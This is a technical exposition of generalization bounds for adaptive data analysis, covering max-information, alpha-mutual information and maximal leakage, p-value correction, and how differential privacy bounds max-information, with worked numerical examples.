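Could a better proof get rid of the log(1/β)? Not in general. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, consider a sample of a single bit that equals 1 with probability 2β, and an algorithm that returns it. The event S = W = 1 has joint probability 2β and product probability 4β², so the approximate max-information is at least

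log((2β − β)/(4β²)) = log(1/(4β)).

(The printed value is log(1/β), which would require a product probability of β².) The description-length bound for two outputs is log(2/β), which exceeds log(1/(4β)) by only log 8 ≈ 2.1 nats, so k grows without limit as β shrinks, even though the output is one bit.

M only needs to count the possible outputs for each fixed setting of the algorithm's random coins. Suppose an algorithm draws 100 random candidate models from a continuous family, without looking at the sample, and returns the one with the lowest training loss. It has infinitely many possible outputs overall, but at most 100 once the coins are fixed. The transfer rule holds with k = log(100/β) for each setting, and averaging over the settings preserves it.

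Dwork and colleagues use this in a procedure called SparseValidate, which protects a holdout set (data kept aside for checking models) from overuse. The analyst asks yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, such as whether a model's accuracy there is at least 90%, and may choose each question based on earlier answers. If the analyst's own random choices are fixed, the answers determine all later questions and the final model, so it is enough to count the possible sequences of answers.

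Suppose the analyst asks up to 1,000 questions and stops at the fifth "no". There are about 8.3 × 10¹² ways to place at most five "no" answers among 1,000, and the logarithm of this number is 29.7. With a holdout set of 10,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁶, the final model's loss on the holdout set is within 0.055 of its population loss. If any pattern of 1,000 answers could occur, the logarithm would be 693 and the bound on this gap would be 0.19. The bound grows mainly with the number of surprising answers, and a long run of expected ones increases it very little.

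### Correcting a p-value

The transfer rule applies to any event, which makes it useful for hypothesis testing. A test computes a statistic from the data, and its p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If an analyst chooses the test before seeing the data and rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is at most 0.05, the probability of a false discovery (rejecting a true null hypothesis) is at most 5%. But if the analyst runs 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses and reports the one with the smallest p-value, the probability of a false discovery is about 64%.

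Bounds on the generalization gap do not help with p-values. They rely on McDiarmid's inequality or something like it, and therefore on functions that change little when one example changes, but p-values are too sensitive. McDiarmid's inequality would force a function with very low sensitivity to stay close to its mean, whereas a continuous p-value is uniform on [0, 1] under the null hypothesis. Rogers and colleagues use this conflict to show that changing a single example can shift the p-value by at least 0.37/√n. At n = 10,000 that is 0.0037, compared with 0.0001 for an average loss.

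Their correction works as follows. Let the algorithm's output W be the chosen test, let δ be the false-discovery probability that the analyst will accept, and suppose that the β-approximate max-information between the data and the choice is at most k. Reject only if the p-value is at most

c = (δ − β)/e^k,

and never reject if β ≥ δ. To prove that this is valid, let O be the event that the null hypothesis of the chosen test is true and its p-value is at most c. Under the product distribution, the choice of test has nothing to do with the data, so Q(O) ≤ c. The transfer rule then gives P(O) ≤ e^k · c + β = δ.

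Suppose an analyst picks one of 10 tests after looking at the data, with δ = 0.05. The description-length bound gives e^k = 10/β, so the cutoff c is β(0.05 − β)/10. This is largest at β = 0.025, where it equals 0.0000625. Esposito and colleagues point out that simply dividing 0.05 by the number of tests gives 0.005, which is 80 times more lenient. The max-information correction is therefore a poor choice for a short list of tests. Its advantage is that the number of tests doesn't appear in the formula for c. If k = 2 at β = 0.01, the cutoff is 0.0054 for any number of tests.

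Mutual information can also provide a value of k, but the resulting cutoff is extremely small. At δ = 0.05, one bit of mutual information gives a cutoff of about 7 × 10⁻²¹, even with the improved bound that Rogers and colleagues derive using max-information. Statisticians have a separate literature on inference after model selection, with corrections tailored to particular procedures. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) adapts tools from adaptive data analysis to common selection problems in that setting.

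### What one must know to find k

The cutoff in the 10-test example was so strict partly because the description-length bound allows for outputs of any probability. If symmetry guarantees that a deterministic rule selects each test with probability exactly 1/10, then the density ratio is never above 10. We can then take β = 0 and k = log 10, and the cutoff returns to 0.005, which is 80 times the cutoff from the description-length bound.

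Usually nobody knows it. The algorithm determines the numerator of the density ratio, P(w | s), but the denominator P(w) is an average over all the samples that the unknown distribution D might have produced. The approximate version also depends on how often large ratios occur. Esposito and colleagues add that approximate max-information rarely has a closed form even when the distribution is known. One of their examples does: the sample is a fair bit, and the algorithm returns it with probability 1 − r and a blank with probability r. Then

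k = log(2 · max{(1 − r − β)/(1 − r), (1 − β)/(1 + r)}).

With r = 0.99, the pure value is log 2, the same as if the algorithm always revealed the bit, but a slack of 0.005 reduces it to zero. In most applications, people bound k using a property of the algorithm, such as its number of possible outputs or its privacy parameters, rather than computing it.

Such a bound k may hold for one distribution, a family of distributions or all distributions, but the transfer rule needs it only for the distribution that generated the data. Dwork and colleagues define the max-information of an algorithm as the largest value over all distributions on samples of size n, including those with dependent examples. The description-length bound holds in this strong sense. Rogers and colleagues introduce a weaker version that takes the largest value only over samples of independent draws from a common distribution.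 The weaker version is enough for the gap bound, since Hoeffding's inequality already requires independent examples. It may not be enough when a second algorithm runs on the same data, because conditioning on the first algorithm's output can make the examples dependent.

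## Alpha-mutual information and maximal leakage

Max-information is hard to compute partly because its reference distribution uses the true law of W. Alpha-mutual information replaces that law with whichever output law brings the reference distribution closest to the joint distribution.

### Sibson's definition

For α > 1, the alpha-mutual information between S and W is

I_α(S, W) = min over Q_W of D_α(P_SW ‖ P_S × Q_W).

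Here P_SW is the joint distribution of the sample and the output. Under P_S × Q_W, the sample has its own distribution P_S and the output is drawn independently from Q_W. Sibson introduced the idea in 1969 as the "information radius". Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2024) argue in *Sibson α-Mutual Information and its Variational Representations* for making it the standard among Rényi-type versions of mutual information.

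The minimum has a closed form. For discrete samples and outputs, let

m_α(w) = (Σ_s P(s) P(w | s)^α)^(1/α),

which is the power mean, of order α, of the probabilities with which different samples produce w.

1. Substituting P(s)P(w | s) for the joint probability in the definition of D_α gives exp((α − 1)D_α) = Σ_w Q(w) · (m_α(w)/Q(w))^α.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the right-hand side is at least (Σ_w m_α(w))^α, whatever Q is.
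3. Equality holds when Q(w) is proportional to m_α(w), so this Q is the minimizer.

Therefore

I_α(S, W) = (α/(α − 1)) log Σ_w m_α(w).

At α = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average P(w), so the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The factor α/(α − 1) diverges at the same time, and the product tends to the mutual information I(S; W), provided that I_α is finite for some α > 1. As α goes to infinity, the power mean becomes a maximum, and the limit is the maximal leakage

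ℒ(S→W) = log Σ_w max_s P(w | s),

where the maximum runs over the samples that can occur. I_α never decreases as α grows, so it always lies between the mutual information and the maximal leakage.

Maximal leakage can be far smaller than pure max-information. If r(w) is the largest density ratio R(s, w) over all samples s, the max-information is the logarithm of the largest r(w), while the leakage is the logarithm of the average of r(W). The earlier deterministic algorithm, which returns a second hypothesis with probability 10⁻¹², has a max-information of 27.6 nats. Its rare output has a ratio of 10¹² but a probability of only 10⁻¹², so the average is 2 and the leakage is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The alpha-mutual information of order 2 is about 0.000002 nats.

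### Leakage as a gain in guessing

Maximal leakage was first a measure of security. Suppose an adversary wants to guess a secret U that depends on the sample, such as whether a certain patient has a disease. Without seeing W, the best guess is right with probability max_u P(u). Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing W can raise the probability of a correct guess, over all possible secrets U.

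To see why this agrees with the formula, note that the best guess after seeing W succeeds with probability

Σ_w max_u P(u)P(w | u) ≤ max_u P(u) · Σ_w max_s P(w | s).

The inequality holds because P(w | u) is an average of the probabilities P(w | s), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If all samples are equally likely and the secret is the sample itself, the two sides are equal. For other sample distributions, an adversary can approach equality by choosing a secret that splits the more likely samples into pieces of nearly equal probability.

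An algorithm that returns its input, a fair bit, with probability 1 − r, and a blank otherwise, raises the chance of guessing the bit from 1/2 to 1 − r/2. Its maximal leakage is therefore log(2 − r), as Esposito and colleagues note. At r = 0.99 this is about 0.01 nats, whereas the pure max-information is still log 2.

### Hölder's inequality, applied twice

Hölder's inequality states that E[XY] ≤ (E[X^a])^(1/a) · (E[Y^b])^(1/b) for non-negative X and Y, if 1/a + 1/b = 1. *Robust Generalization via α-Mutual Information* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2020) uses it once for the sample and once for the output.

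Let B_w be the set of samples for which the bad event B occurs with the fixed output w, and let q_max be the largest value of P(S ∈ B_w) over all outputs.

1. Averaging the density ratio over the product distribution, first over S and then over W, gives p = E_W[E_S[1{S ∈ B_W} · R(S, W)]].
2. For each output w, apply Hölder's inequality to the inner average, with exponent α/(α − 1) on the indicator and α on the ratio. A power of an indicator is the same indicator, so the inner average is at most P(S ∈ B_w)^((α−1)/α) · (E_S[R(S, w)^α])^(1/α).
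3. Apply it again to the average over W, now with exponents ∞ and 1. This amounts to replacing P(S ∈ B_W) by its largest value and taking it outside the average.
4. What remains is E_W[(E_S[R^α])^(1/α)]. The factors P(w) cancel, leaving Σ_w m_α(w), which equals exp(((α − 1)/α) I_α).

The result is

p ≤ q_max^((α−1)/α) · exp(((α − 1)/α) I_α(S, W)).

If step 3 also used the exponents α/(α − 1) and α, the result would be the earlier Rényi bound, which has D_α in place of I_α and the average of P(S ∈ B_W) in place of its maximum. For the generalization gap, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same upper bound on the average and the maximum, so the new bound is at least as good because I_α ≤ D_α.

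As α goes to infinity, the bound becomes p ≤ q_max · exp(ℒ). An algorithm with M possible outputs has leakage at most log M, because each term in the leakage sum is at most 1. This gives the union bound p ≤ M · q_max. In the earlier example with 100 outputs, the threshold drops back to 0.031, from 0.041 with max-information. An analyst who picks one of 10 tests can use a p-value cutoff of 0.005 without knowing how often each test would be chosen.

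Esposito and colleagues show that exp(ℒ) can't be replaced by a smaller number if the inequality must hold for every sample distribution and every event. Their worst case is the guessing game again. S is uniform over the samples that are most likely to have produced some output, and B is the event that S is the sample most likely to have produced W. Under this distribution, S need not consist of n independent draws, and B need not involve a large generalization gap, so their result doesn't rule out better bounds for learning.

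### Data processing and variational forms

Liu and colleagues recover both bounds with their indicator argument. I_α is a Rényi divergence between the joint distribution and P_S × Q*, where Q* is the minimizing distribution. The earlier indicator inequality for Rényi divergences therefore holds with I_α in place of D_α and q_α in place of q, where q_α is the probability of B under P_S × Q*. The Hölder bound is loose in two places, because it follows from this inequality by dropping the second term on the left and replacing q_α with q_max.

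For leakage, they start from the hockey-stick inequality. Given the output w, the density ratio never exceeds r(w), so choosing t = r(w) makes the excess term zero. Averaging over outputs gives

p ≤ E_W[r(W) · P(S ∈ B_W)] ≤ q_max · exp(ℒ).

The pure max-information bound uses the same t, the largest r(w), for every output w. Letting t vary with w replaces that maximum with an average. Liu and colleagues point out that Hellström and Durisi's approach, which uses the strong converse lemma, recovers the leakage bound only up to a logarithmic term.

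A variational form writes I_α as the solution of an optimization over functions. Esposito and colleagues prove that, for α > 1, exp(((α − 1)/α) I_α) is the largest possible value of

E[g(S, W)] / max_w (E_S[g(S, w)^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

over non-negative functions g, with the numerator averaged over the joint distribution. Taking g to be the indicator of B gives the Hölder bound. Other choices bound expectations directly. With g = exp(λ·gen) and α → ∞, we get

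E[exp(λ·gen(W, S))] ≤ exp(ℒ + λ²/(8n)).

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed hypothesis has the same expression without ℒ. The rest of that proof applies unchanged and gives P(gen > η) ≤ exp(ℒ − 2nη²).

### Sample size and the choice of α

The losses don't have to lie in [0, 1]. It is enough that they are σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that E[exp(λ(ℓ(w, Z) − L(w)))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every w and λ. By Hoeffding's lemma, losses in [0, 1] satisfy this with σ = 1/2. For any fixed output, the absolute gap then exceeds η with probability at most 2 exp(−nη²/(2σ²)). Inserting this for q_max and setting the bound equal to δ gives the sample size

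n = (2σ²/η²) · (I_α + log 2 + (α/(α − 1)) log(1/δ)).

As with the Rényi bounds, a smaller α lowers I_α but increases the factor on log(1/δ), and the bound becomes trivial at α = 1.

Suppose I_α is 20 nats at all three orders, losses lie in [0, 1] and δ = 10⁻⁶. An absolute gap of at most 0.1 then requires 8,634 examples at α = 1.1, 2,417 at α = 2 and 1,726 with maximal leakage. A finite order requires fewer examples than maximal leakage only if its I_α is smaller than the leakage by more than log(1/δ)/(α − 1). At δ = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is 13.8 nats for α = 2 and 138 nats for α = 1.1.

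For an example in which I_α does vary, fix n distinct inputs and let their labels be independent fair coin flips. An algorithm flips each label with probability 1/4 and returns the result as its prediction for that input. New data consist of fresh labels for the same inputs. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, since it needs independent examples but not identically distributed ones. The training error is about 1/4 and the error on fresh labels is 1/2, so the true gap is about 0.25.

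Each label contributes log 2 + log((1/4)^α + (3/4)^α)/(α − 1) nats to I_α, and independent contributions add up. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the bounds on the gap are:

| Order α | I_α per label (nats) | Bound, n = 100 | Bound, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.142 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| ∞ (maximal leakage) | 0.405 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The bound with α = 1.1 is nearly useless for 100 labels, because the log(1/δ) term dominates, but it is the smallest for 10,000 labels, where the information term dominates. If α approaches 1 slowly enough as n grows, the bound approaches √(0.131/2) ≈ 0.256, barely above the true gap.

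The inequality holds for every α simultaneously, so anyone who knows I_α at all orders can choose the α that gives the tightest bound. Esposito and colleagues say that finding the best trade-off in general is an open problem, but they show that, for fixed α, the logarithmic dependence on δ is optimal up to constants. Learning an arbitrary labeling of d points requires at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/η examples, even when some hypothesis has zero error.

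For some algorithms, no order α gives a useful bound. For the discrete version of the rare leaker with n = 10,000 and η = 1/2, the bound on the failure probability is at least 0.99 for every α, while the true probability is 0.01. This happens because I_α has no slack β for excluding the rare leaks.

### Additive noise

Maximal leakage is easy to calculate when an algorithm adds noise to a number. Suppose g(S) lies between a and c, and the algorithm returns g(S) + N, where N has the Laplace density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). Because the output is continuous, the sum in the leakage formula becomes an integral over outputs y of the largest density at y under any sample.

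1. For y between a and c, a sample with g(s) = y gives the largest density, 1/(2b). This part of the integral is (c − a)/(2b).
2. For y above c, the best sample has g(s) = c, and integrating the upper tail of the noise gives 1/2.
3. For y below a, the lower tail gives another 1/2.

The leakage is therefore

ℒ = log(1 + (c − a)/(2b)).

(Esposito and colleagues' lemma has b in place of 2b, but their proof gives 2b.) If g does not take every value between a and c, this is an upper bound.

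The same calculation works for any noise whose density has a single peak, with the height of the peak in place of 1/(2b). Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives log(1 + (c − a)/(σ√(2π))), and exponential noise with mean b gives log(1 + (c − a)/b). Leakage grows slowly as the noise shrinks. For a number between 0 and 1 with Laplace noise, the leakage is 3.9 nats at b = 0.01 and 6.2 nats at b = 0.001.

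However, the range must be bounded. Esposito and colleagues calculate that adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² to a Gaussian variable with variance v gives I_α = ½ log(1 + αv/σ²). This is finite for every finite α, but the maximal leakage is infinite.

### Choosing a hypothesis by its noisy error

Suppose an algorithm adds independent Laplace noise of scale bᵢ to the training error of each of M hypotheses and returns the one with the smallest total. It computes its choice from the list of noisy errors, and post-processing cannot increase leakage, so the leakage of the list is an upper bound. The density of the list is a product with one factor per hypothesis, and we can maximize each factor separately. Since training errors lie in [0, 1],

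ℒ(S→W) ≤ Σᵢ log(1 + 1/(2bᵢ)).

With 10 hypotheses and bᵢ = 0.1, this is 17.9 nats. Counting the possible outputs gives log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, with or without noise. The larger figure is useful if the algorithm publishes all ten noisy errors, because it covers any hypothesis an analyst chooses after reading them.

With infinitely many hypotheses, counting outputs gives no bound. Laplace noise fails too, because some noise terms will be arbitrarily far below zero and there will be no smallest total. Esposito and colleagues use exponential noise, which is never negative, with mean bᵢ = i^1.1/n^(1/3) for the i-th hypothesis. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x,

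ℒ(S→W) ≤ n^(1/3) Σᵢ i^(−1.1) ≤ 11n^(1/3),

which grows more slowly than n, so at any fixed threshold the failure probability eventually falls exponentially.

Xu and Raginsky had already analyzed this kind of algorithm using mutual information. Esposito and colleagues observe that the mutual information is hard to compute here, and that Xu and Raginsky effectively bound it by the maximal leakage.

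The guarantee is simple to derive but weak. At n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the leakage bound is 237 nats and the gap is at most 0.112. A union bound that gives the i-th hypothesis a share of δ proportional to i^(−1.1) needs no noise and limits the gap to at most 0.032 for each of the first sixteen hypotheses. From the seventeenth hypothesis on, the average noise exceeds 1, the entire range of the loss, so the algorithm strongly favors hypotheses early in the list. Esposito and colleagues also warn that noise can shrink the gap while raising both the training loss and the population loss.

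### What one must know about the data

The leakage formula contains no sample probabilities, so the data distribution matters only through its support, the set of samples that can occur. If the support is unknown, taking the maximum over all conceivable samples gives an upper bound on the leakage.

At a finite order, m_α(w) weights each sample by P(s), so computing I_α exactly requires the data distribution. Computing the chi-squared divergence also requires it, although the divergence can be much smaller than exp(ℒ) − 1. For a fair bit that the algorithm flips with probability ε < 1/2, Esposito and colleagues give χ² = (1 − 2ε)², whereas exp(ℒ) − 1 = 1 − 2ε. Liu and colleagues find cases with Gaussian and Laplace noise in which the chi-squared bound is tighter than the leakage bound.

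We can still bound I_α without knowing the distribution. For any output law Q,

I_α(S, W) ≤ max_s D_α(P(· | s) ‖ Q),

because using Q in place of the minimizer can only increase the divergence, and an average over samples cannot exceed the largest term. With the best Q, the right-hand side equals the largest I_α over all sample distributions, at least when there are finitely many samples. Esposito and colleagues describe this value as the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the conditional laws P(· | s), with D_α as the distance.

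In high dimensions, using a finite α can be much better than using leakage. Suppose an algorithm computes a vector of 1,000 numbers that can lie anywhere in the unit ball, then adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each coordinate. Integrating the largest density at each output gives a leakage of about √1,000 − 1/2 ≈ 31 nats. To bound I_α for finite α, we can take Q to be the distribution of the noise alone. The Rényi divergence of order α between two Gaussians with identity covariance is α/2 times the squared distance between their means. That squared distance is at most 1 here, so I_α ≤ α/2 in any number of dimensions.

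With this bound on I_α, we can solve the trade-off exactly. The sum α/2 + (α/(α − 1)) log(1/δ) is smallest at α = 1 + √(2 log(1/δ)), where it equals (√log(1/δ) + 1/√2)². At δ = 10⁻⁶, the best order is about 6.3 and the sum is 19.6. The corresponding sum for leakage is about 45, so using the finite order cuts the number of examples needed by more than half.

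## Differential privacy bounded through max-information

Max-information depends on the unknown distribution of the data. If the examples are independent, differential privacy, which is a property of the algorithm alone, gives a good bound on max-information whatever that distribution is.

### Three definitions of privacy

Call two samples of the same size neighbors if they differ in one example. An algorithm A is (ε, δ_dp)-differentially private if, for all neighbors s and s′ and every set O of outputs,

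P(A(s) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(s′) ∈ O) + δ_dp.

Both samples are fixed, so the only randomness is the algorithm's own. Privacy is pure if δ_dp = 0 and approximate otherwise. For instance, with ε = 0.05 and δ_dp = 0, replacing one patient's record changes the probability of any output by at most about 5%. A deterministic algorithm can satisfy the definition with δ_dp < 1 only if its output does not depend on the sample. If two neighboring samples led to different outputs, some output would have probability 1 on one sample and 0 on the other.

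Rényi differential privacy of order α and level ε requires D_α(A(s)‖A(s′)) ≤ ε for all neighbors. It limits a moment of the ratio between the two output distributions, whereas pure privacy limits the ratio itself. The exponential tail bound on R from earlier, P(R > t) ≤ exp((α − 1)(D_α − log t)), applies to these two distributions as well. Setting its right-hand side equal to δ_dp shows that Rényi privacy implies

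(ε + log(1/δ_dp)/(α − 1), δ_dp)-differential privacy

for every δ_dp between 0 and 1. There is no converse. An approximately private algorithm may, with probability δ_dp, return something that it would never return on the neighboring sample, and D_α is then infinite.

### Laplace and Gaussian noise

Most private algorithms add noise to something they compute from the sample. Let g(S) be a number that changes by at most Δ when one example changes. The Laplace mechanism returns g(S) + N, where N has density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). For neighbors s and s′, the densities at any output y differ by a factor of at most

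exp(|g(s) − g(s′)|/b) ≤ exp(Δ/b),

so b = Δ/ε gives pure ε-differential privacy. The average loss of a fixed hypothesis has Δ = 1/n. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the noise therefore has scale 0.002, which hardly affects the reported average.

The Gaussian mechanism is more common for vectors such as gradients. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σΔ to each coordinate of g(S), where Δ is the largest Euclidean distance g(S) can move when one example changes. The log ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities is linear in the output and therefore unbounded, so the mechanism is not purely private for any ε. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) give two standard guarantees for it in *From Privacy to Generalization*. The mechanism is (ε, δ_dp)-private for ε and δ_dp below 1 if σ ≥ √(2 log(1.25/δ_dp))/ε, and it has Rényi privacy of every order α > 1 at level α/(2σ²).

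Rogers and colleagues emphasize another practical advantage of approximate privacy. When an analyst runs many private analyses on one data set, the total ε grows in proportion to the number of analyses under pure privacy, but only with the square root of that number under approximate privacy.

### Changing the examples one at a time

Pure privacy gives a bound on max-information almost immediately. Any two samples s and s′ of size n differ in at most n examples, so we can turn one into the other in n steps, passing through a chain of neighbors. Each step changes the probability of an output w by a factor of at most e^ε. Hence

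P(w | s) ≤ e^(nε) · P(w | s′).

The pure max-information k is at most the log of the largest such factor, so k ≤ nε. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* gives this argument and notes that it holds for every distribution on samples, including those with dependent examples.

The bound is weak when applied to the generalization gap. With k = nε and β = 0, the transfer rule gives a threshold of √(ε/2 + log(2/δ)/(2n)). At n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 0.160, compared with 0.027 for a hypothesis chosen in advance. The term ε/2 doesn't shrink as n grows, and halving the threshold requires an ε about four times smaller.

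### Why independent examples help

To reach nε, all n examples would have to push the log density ratio in the same direction by the full amount ε. Independent examples almost never do this. By the chain rule,

log R(S, W) = Λ₁ + … + Λₙ, where Λᵢ = log [P(Zᵢ | W, Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁) / P(Zᵢ)].

Each Λᵢ compares the i-th example's original probability with its probability given the output and the earlier examples. Subtracting its conditional mean from each Λᵢ gives a martingale step, which has mean zero given everything before it. Bounded steps of this kind mostly cancel, so their sum is typically of order ε√n instead of nε.

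The following proof specializes the one by Lampert and colleagues to pure differential privacy. It uses Hoeffding's lemma, E[exp(s(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(s²ε²/8) for a random variable X with values in an interval of length ε.

1. Fix W and the earlier examples. By Bayes' rule, Λᵢ is the log of P(W | Z₁, …, Zᵢ) minus a term that does not depend on Zᵢ. The probability P(W | Z₁, …, Zᵢ) averages over the later examples, whose distribution is the same whatever value Zᵢ takes. Privacy applies inside this average, so changing Zᵢ changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε. Hence Λᵢ lies in an interval of length ε.
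2. Given W and the earlier examples, the value z of the i-th example has probability P(z) · exp(Λᵢ(z)). The conditional mean of exp(−Λᵢ) is therefore the sum of P(z) over all z, which is 1. Hoeffding's lemma with s = −1 then shows that the conditional mean of Λᵢ is at most ε²/8.
3. For any λ > 0, Hoeffding's lemma with s = λ bounds the conditional mean of exp(λΛᵢ) by exp(λ(1 + λ)ε²/8).
4. Taking these conditional means one after another, from the last example back to the first, gives E_P[R^λ] ≤ exp(nλ(1 + λ)ε²/8).
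5. By Markov's inequality, P(R > e^k) ≤ exp(nλ(1 + λ)ε²/8 − λk). Set the right-hand side equal to β and choose λ = √(8 log(1/β)/(nε²)), which gives the smallest k.

The strong converse lemma then turns the tail bound on R into

k ≤ nε²/8 + ε√(n log(1/β)/2).

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and β = 5 × 10⁻⁷, this is 3.1 + 13.5 = 16.6 nats, compared with 500 nats from the first argument.

Step 1 relies on the examples being independent. If all n examples were copies of a single draw, changing the first would change all the others too, and Λ₁ alone could be as large as nε.

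### How the constant fell from 1/2 to 1/8

Dwork and colleagues proved the first bound of this form in 2015,

k ≤ nε²/2 + ε√(n log(2/β)/2).

For a fixed output w, log R(S, w) is a function of a fresh sample S. Changing one example moves this function by at most ε, and its mean is at most 0 by Jensen's inequality. By McDiarmid's inequality, it therefore exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nε²)). Given the output w, samples at which the log ratio is t are e^t times as likely as they are in a fresh draw. The product of this factor and the McDiarmid bound is below 1 only if 2t²/(nε²) > t, that is, if t > nε²/2.

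Bounding the mean of log R for a fresh sample by 0 loses the factor of 4. When ε is small and the steps are as large as privacy allows, this mean is close to −nε²/8. With that value instead of 0 in McDiarmid's inequality, the same calculation gives nε²/8.

In 2016, Rogers and colleagues extended the result to approximate privacy, where a single Λᵢ can be arbitrarily large. They show that |Λᵢ| ≤ 6ε except with small probability, replace the exceptional values by zero and apply Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales. For ε ≤ 1/2 and δ_dp < ε, this gives

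k of order nε² + n√(δ_dp/ε), at β = e^(−nε²) plus a term of order n√(δ_dp/ε).

This settled the rate, but the theorem is hard to use for numerical bounds. The explicit bound on the mean of each step contains 72ε², hundreds of times the ε²/8 above. The slack is also tied to ε. At n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, e^(−nε²) is 0.37, so the stated theorem covers no useful failure probability unless we treat the algorithm as less private than it is. This restriction comes from a choice of parameter at the end of the proof, which could have left β free. Keeping n√(δ_dp/ε) below 10⁻⁶ at n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05 also requires δ_dp to be below about 5 × 10⁻²².

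Liu and colleagues combine this theorem with their hockey-stick inequality to bound the gap of approximately private algorithms, and leave its constants unspecified. They also observe that, of the divergences they study, only the hockey-stick divergence has a finite, nontrivial bound in terms of ε and δ_dp. The rare outputs that δ_dp permits make the other divergences infinite or their bounds trivial.

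### The 2026 theorem

Lampert and colleagues remove these restrictions. Let A be (ε, δ_dp)-differentially private, let the n examples be independent draws from one distribution, and let β₀ = β − nδ_dp be positive. Then k is at most the smaller of nε and

nε²/8 + ε√(n log(1/β₀)/2) + (nδ_dp/β₀) · c,

where c = e^(2ε) + ε − 1 + exp(√(32 log(1/β₀)/n)). For small ε and large n, c is only slightly above 1. At β = nδ_dp exactly, the bound nε still holds. With δ_dp = 0, the last term vanishes and we recover the bound for pure privacy.

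The proof caps each density ratio exp(Λᵢ) at e^ε. This discards at most δ_dp of the probability per example, or nδ_dp in total, so only β₀ of the slack remains for the tail. After capping, Λᵢ can still vary by more than ε, since the ratio may be high for one value of Zᵢ and very low for another. But the average amount by which pairs of values violate the factor e^ε is at most δ_dp per example, so the proof uses a version of Hoeffding's lemma that allows for this small excess. The last term arises because, in the worst case, all of the excess falls on an event of probability β₀, where its average is nδ_dp/β₀.

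The table shows the effect of δ_dp for n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with β = δ/2.

| δ_dp | Bound on k (nats) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 | 0.040 |
| 10⁻¹² | 16.6 | 0.040 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 17.0 | 0.040 |
| 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 23.0 | 0.044 |
| 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 88.4 | 0.072 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 500 | 0.160 |
| above 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | none | none |

When its additive parameter is below about 10⁻¹¹, approximate differential privacy gives a generalization bound almost as strong as pure differential privacy does. Dividing δ differently between the two terms of the transfer rule moves this cutoff, but never above δ/n = 10⁻¹⁰.

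### Why β cannot fall below n·δ_dp

Lampert and colleagues show with an example that the cutoff is not a weakness of the proof. Suppose each of the n records takes one of M equally likely values, and nδ_dp < 1. With probability nδ_dp, their algorithm picks a record at random and publishes its position and value, so each record is published with probability δ_dp. Otherwise it returns a blank.

Changing one record affects the output only if the algorithm publishes that record, which has probability δ_dp. The algorithm is therefore (0, δ_dp)-differentially private. Now consider the event that the output shows a value together with a position at which the sample really has that value. Its joint probability is nδ_dp. Under the product distribution, a published value matches an independent sample with probability 1/M, so the event has probability nδ_dp/M. For any β < nδ_dp, the definition of max-information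 gives

k ≥ log((nδ_dp − β)/(nδ_dp/M)) = log M + log(1 − β/(nδ_dp)).

Since M can be as large as we like, no bound that depends only on n, ε, δ_dp and β can hold.

Such an algorithm need not overfit, because memorizing one published record can lower a hypothesis's training loss by at most 1/n. The barrier limits what we can prove about approximately private algorithms through max-information, and arguments that bound the gap directly may avoid it. Those direct bounds must still depend on δ_dp, however. The rare leaker with p = 0.01 is (0, 0.01)-differentially private, because its two possible behaviors have the same probabilities on every sample, and its gap is 1 with probability 0.01.

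### Dependent examples

For pure privacy, the bound nε holds even when the examples are dependent. Rogers and colleagues prove that approximate privacy gives no comparable guarantee. Their proof uses an error-correcting code, which is a set of n-bit strings, called codewords, any two of which differ in many positions.

The private algorithm receives a code and a sample of n bits. It counts the positions in which the sample differs from the nearest codeword and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count. If the noisy count is small, it returns that codeword; otherwise it returns a blank. Changing one bit of the sample changes the count by at most one. It can change which codeword is nearest only if the sample is far from every codeword, and then the algorithm almost always returns a blank. The algorithm is therefore (ε, δ_dp)-differentially private for any such code.

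If the sample is a codeword, however, the algorithm returns the entire sample with probability at least 1 − δ_dp. An algorithm run beforehand can ensure that the sample is a codeword by outputting a code that contains it, which takes only on the order of log(1/δ_dp) · log(n)/ε bits. The sample's bits were independent and fair, but conditional on that output the sample is a random codeword, so the theorem no longer applies. An analyst who combines approximate privacy with outputs of short description length must therefore run the private algorithm first.

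### From privacy to a bound on the gap

For pure privacy, the max-information bound leads to a simple formula. The transfer rule gives the threshold η = √((k + log(4/δ))/(2n)), where k has slack β = δ/2. Inserting the bound on k and squaring,

η² = ε²/16 + ε√(log(2/δ)/(8n)) + log(4/δ)/(2n).

Now compare this with

(ε/4 + √(log(4/δ)/(2n)))² = ε²/16 + ε√(log(4/δ)/(8n)) + log(4/δ)/(2n).

The first and last terms agree, and the middle term is slightly larger in the second line because log(4/δ) exceeds log(2/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

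|gen(W, S)| ≤ ε/4 + √(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

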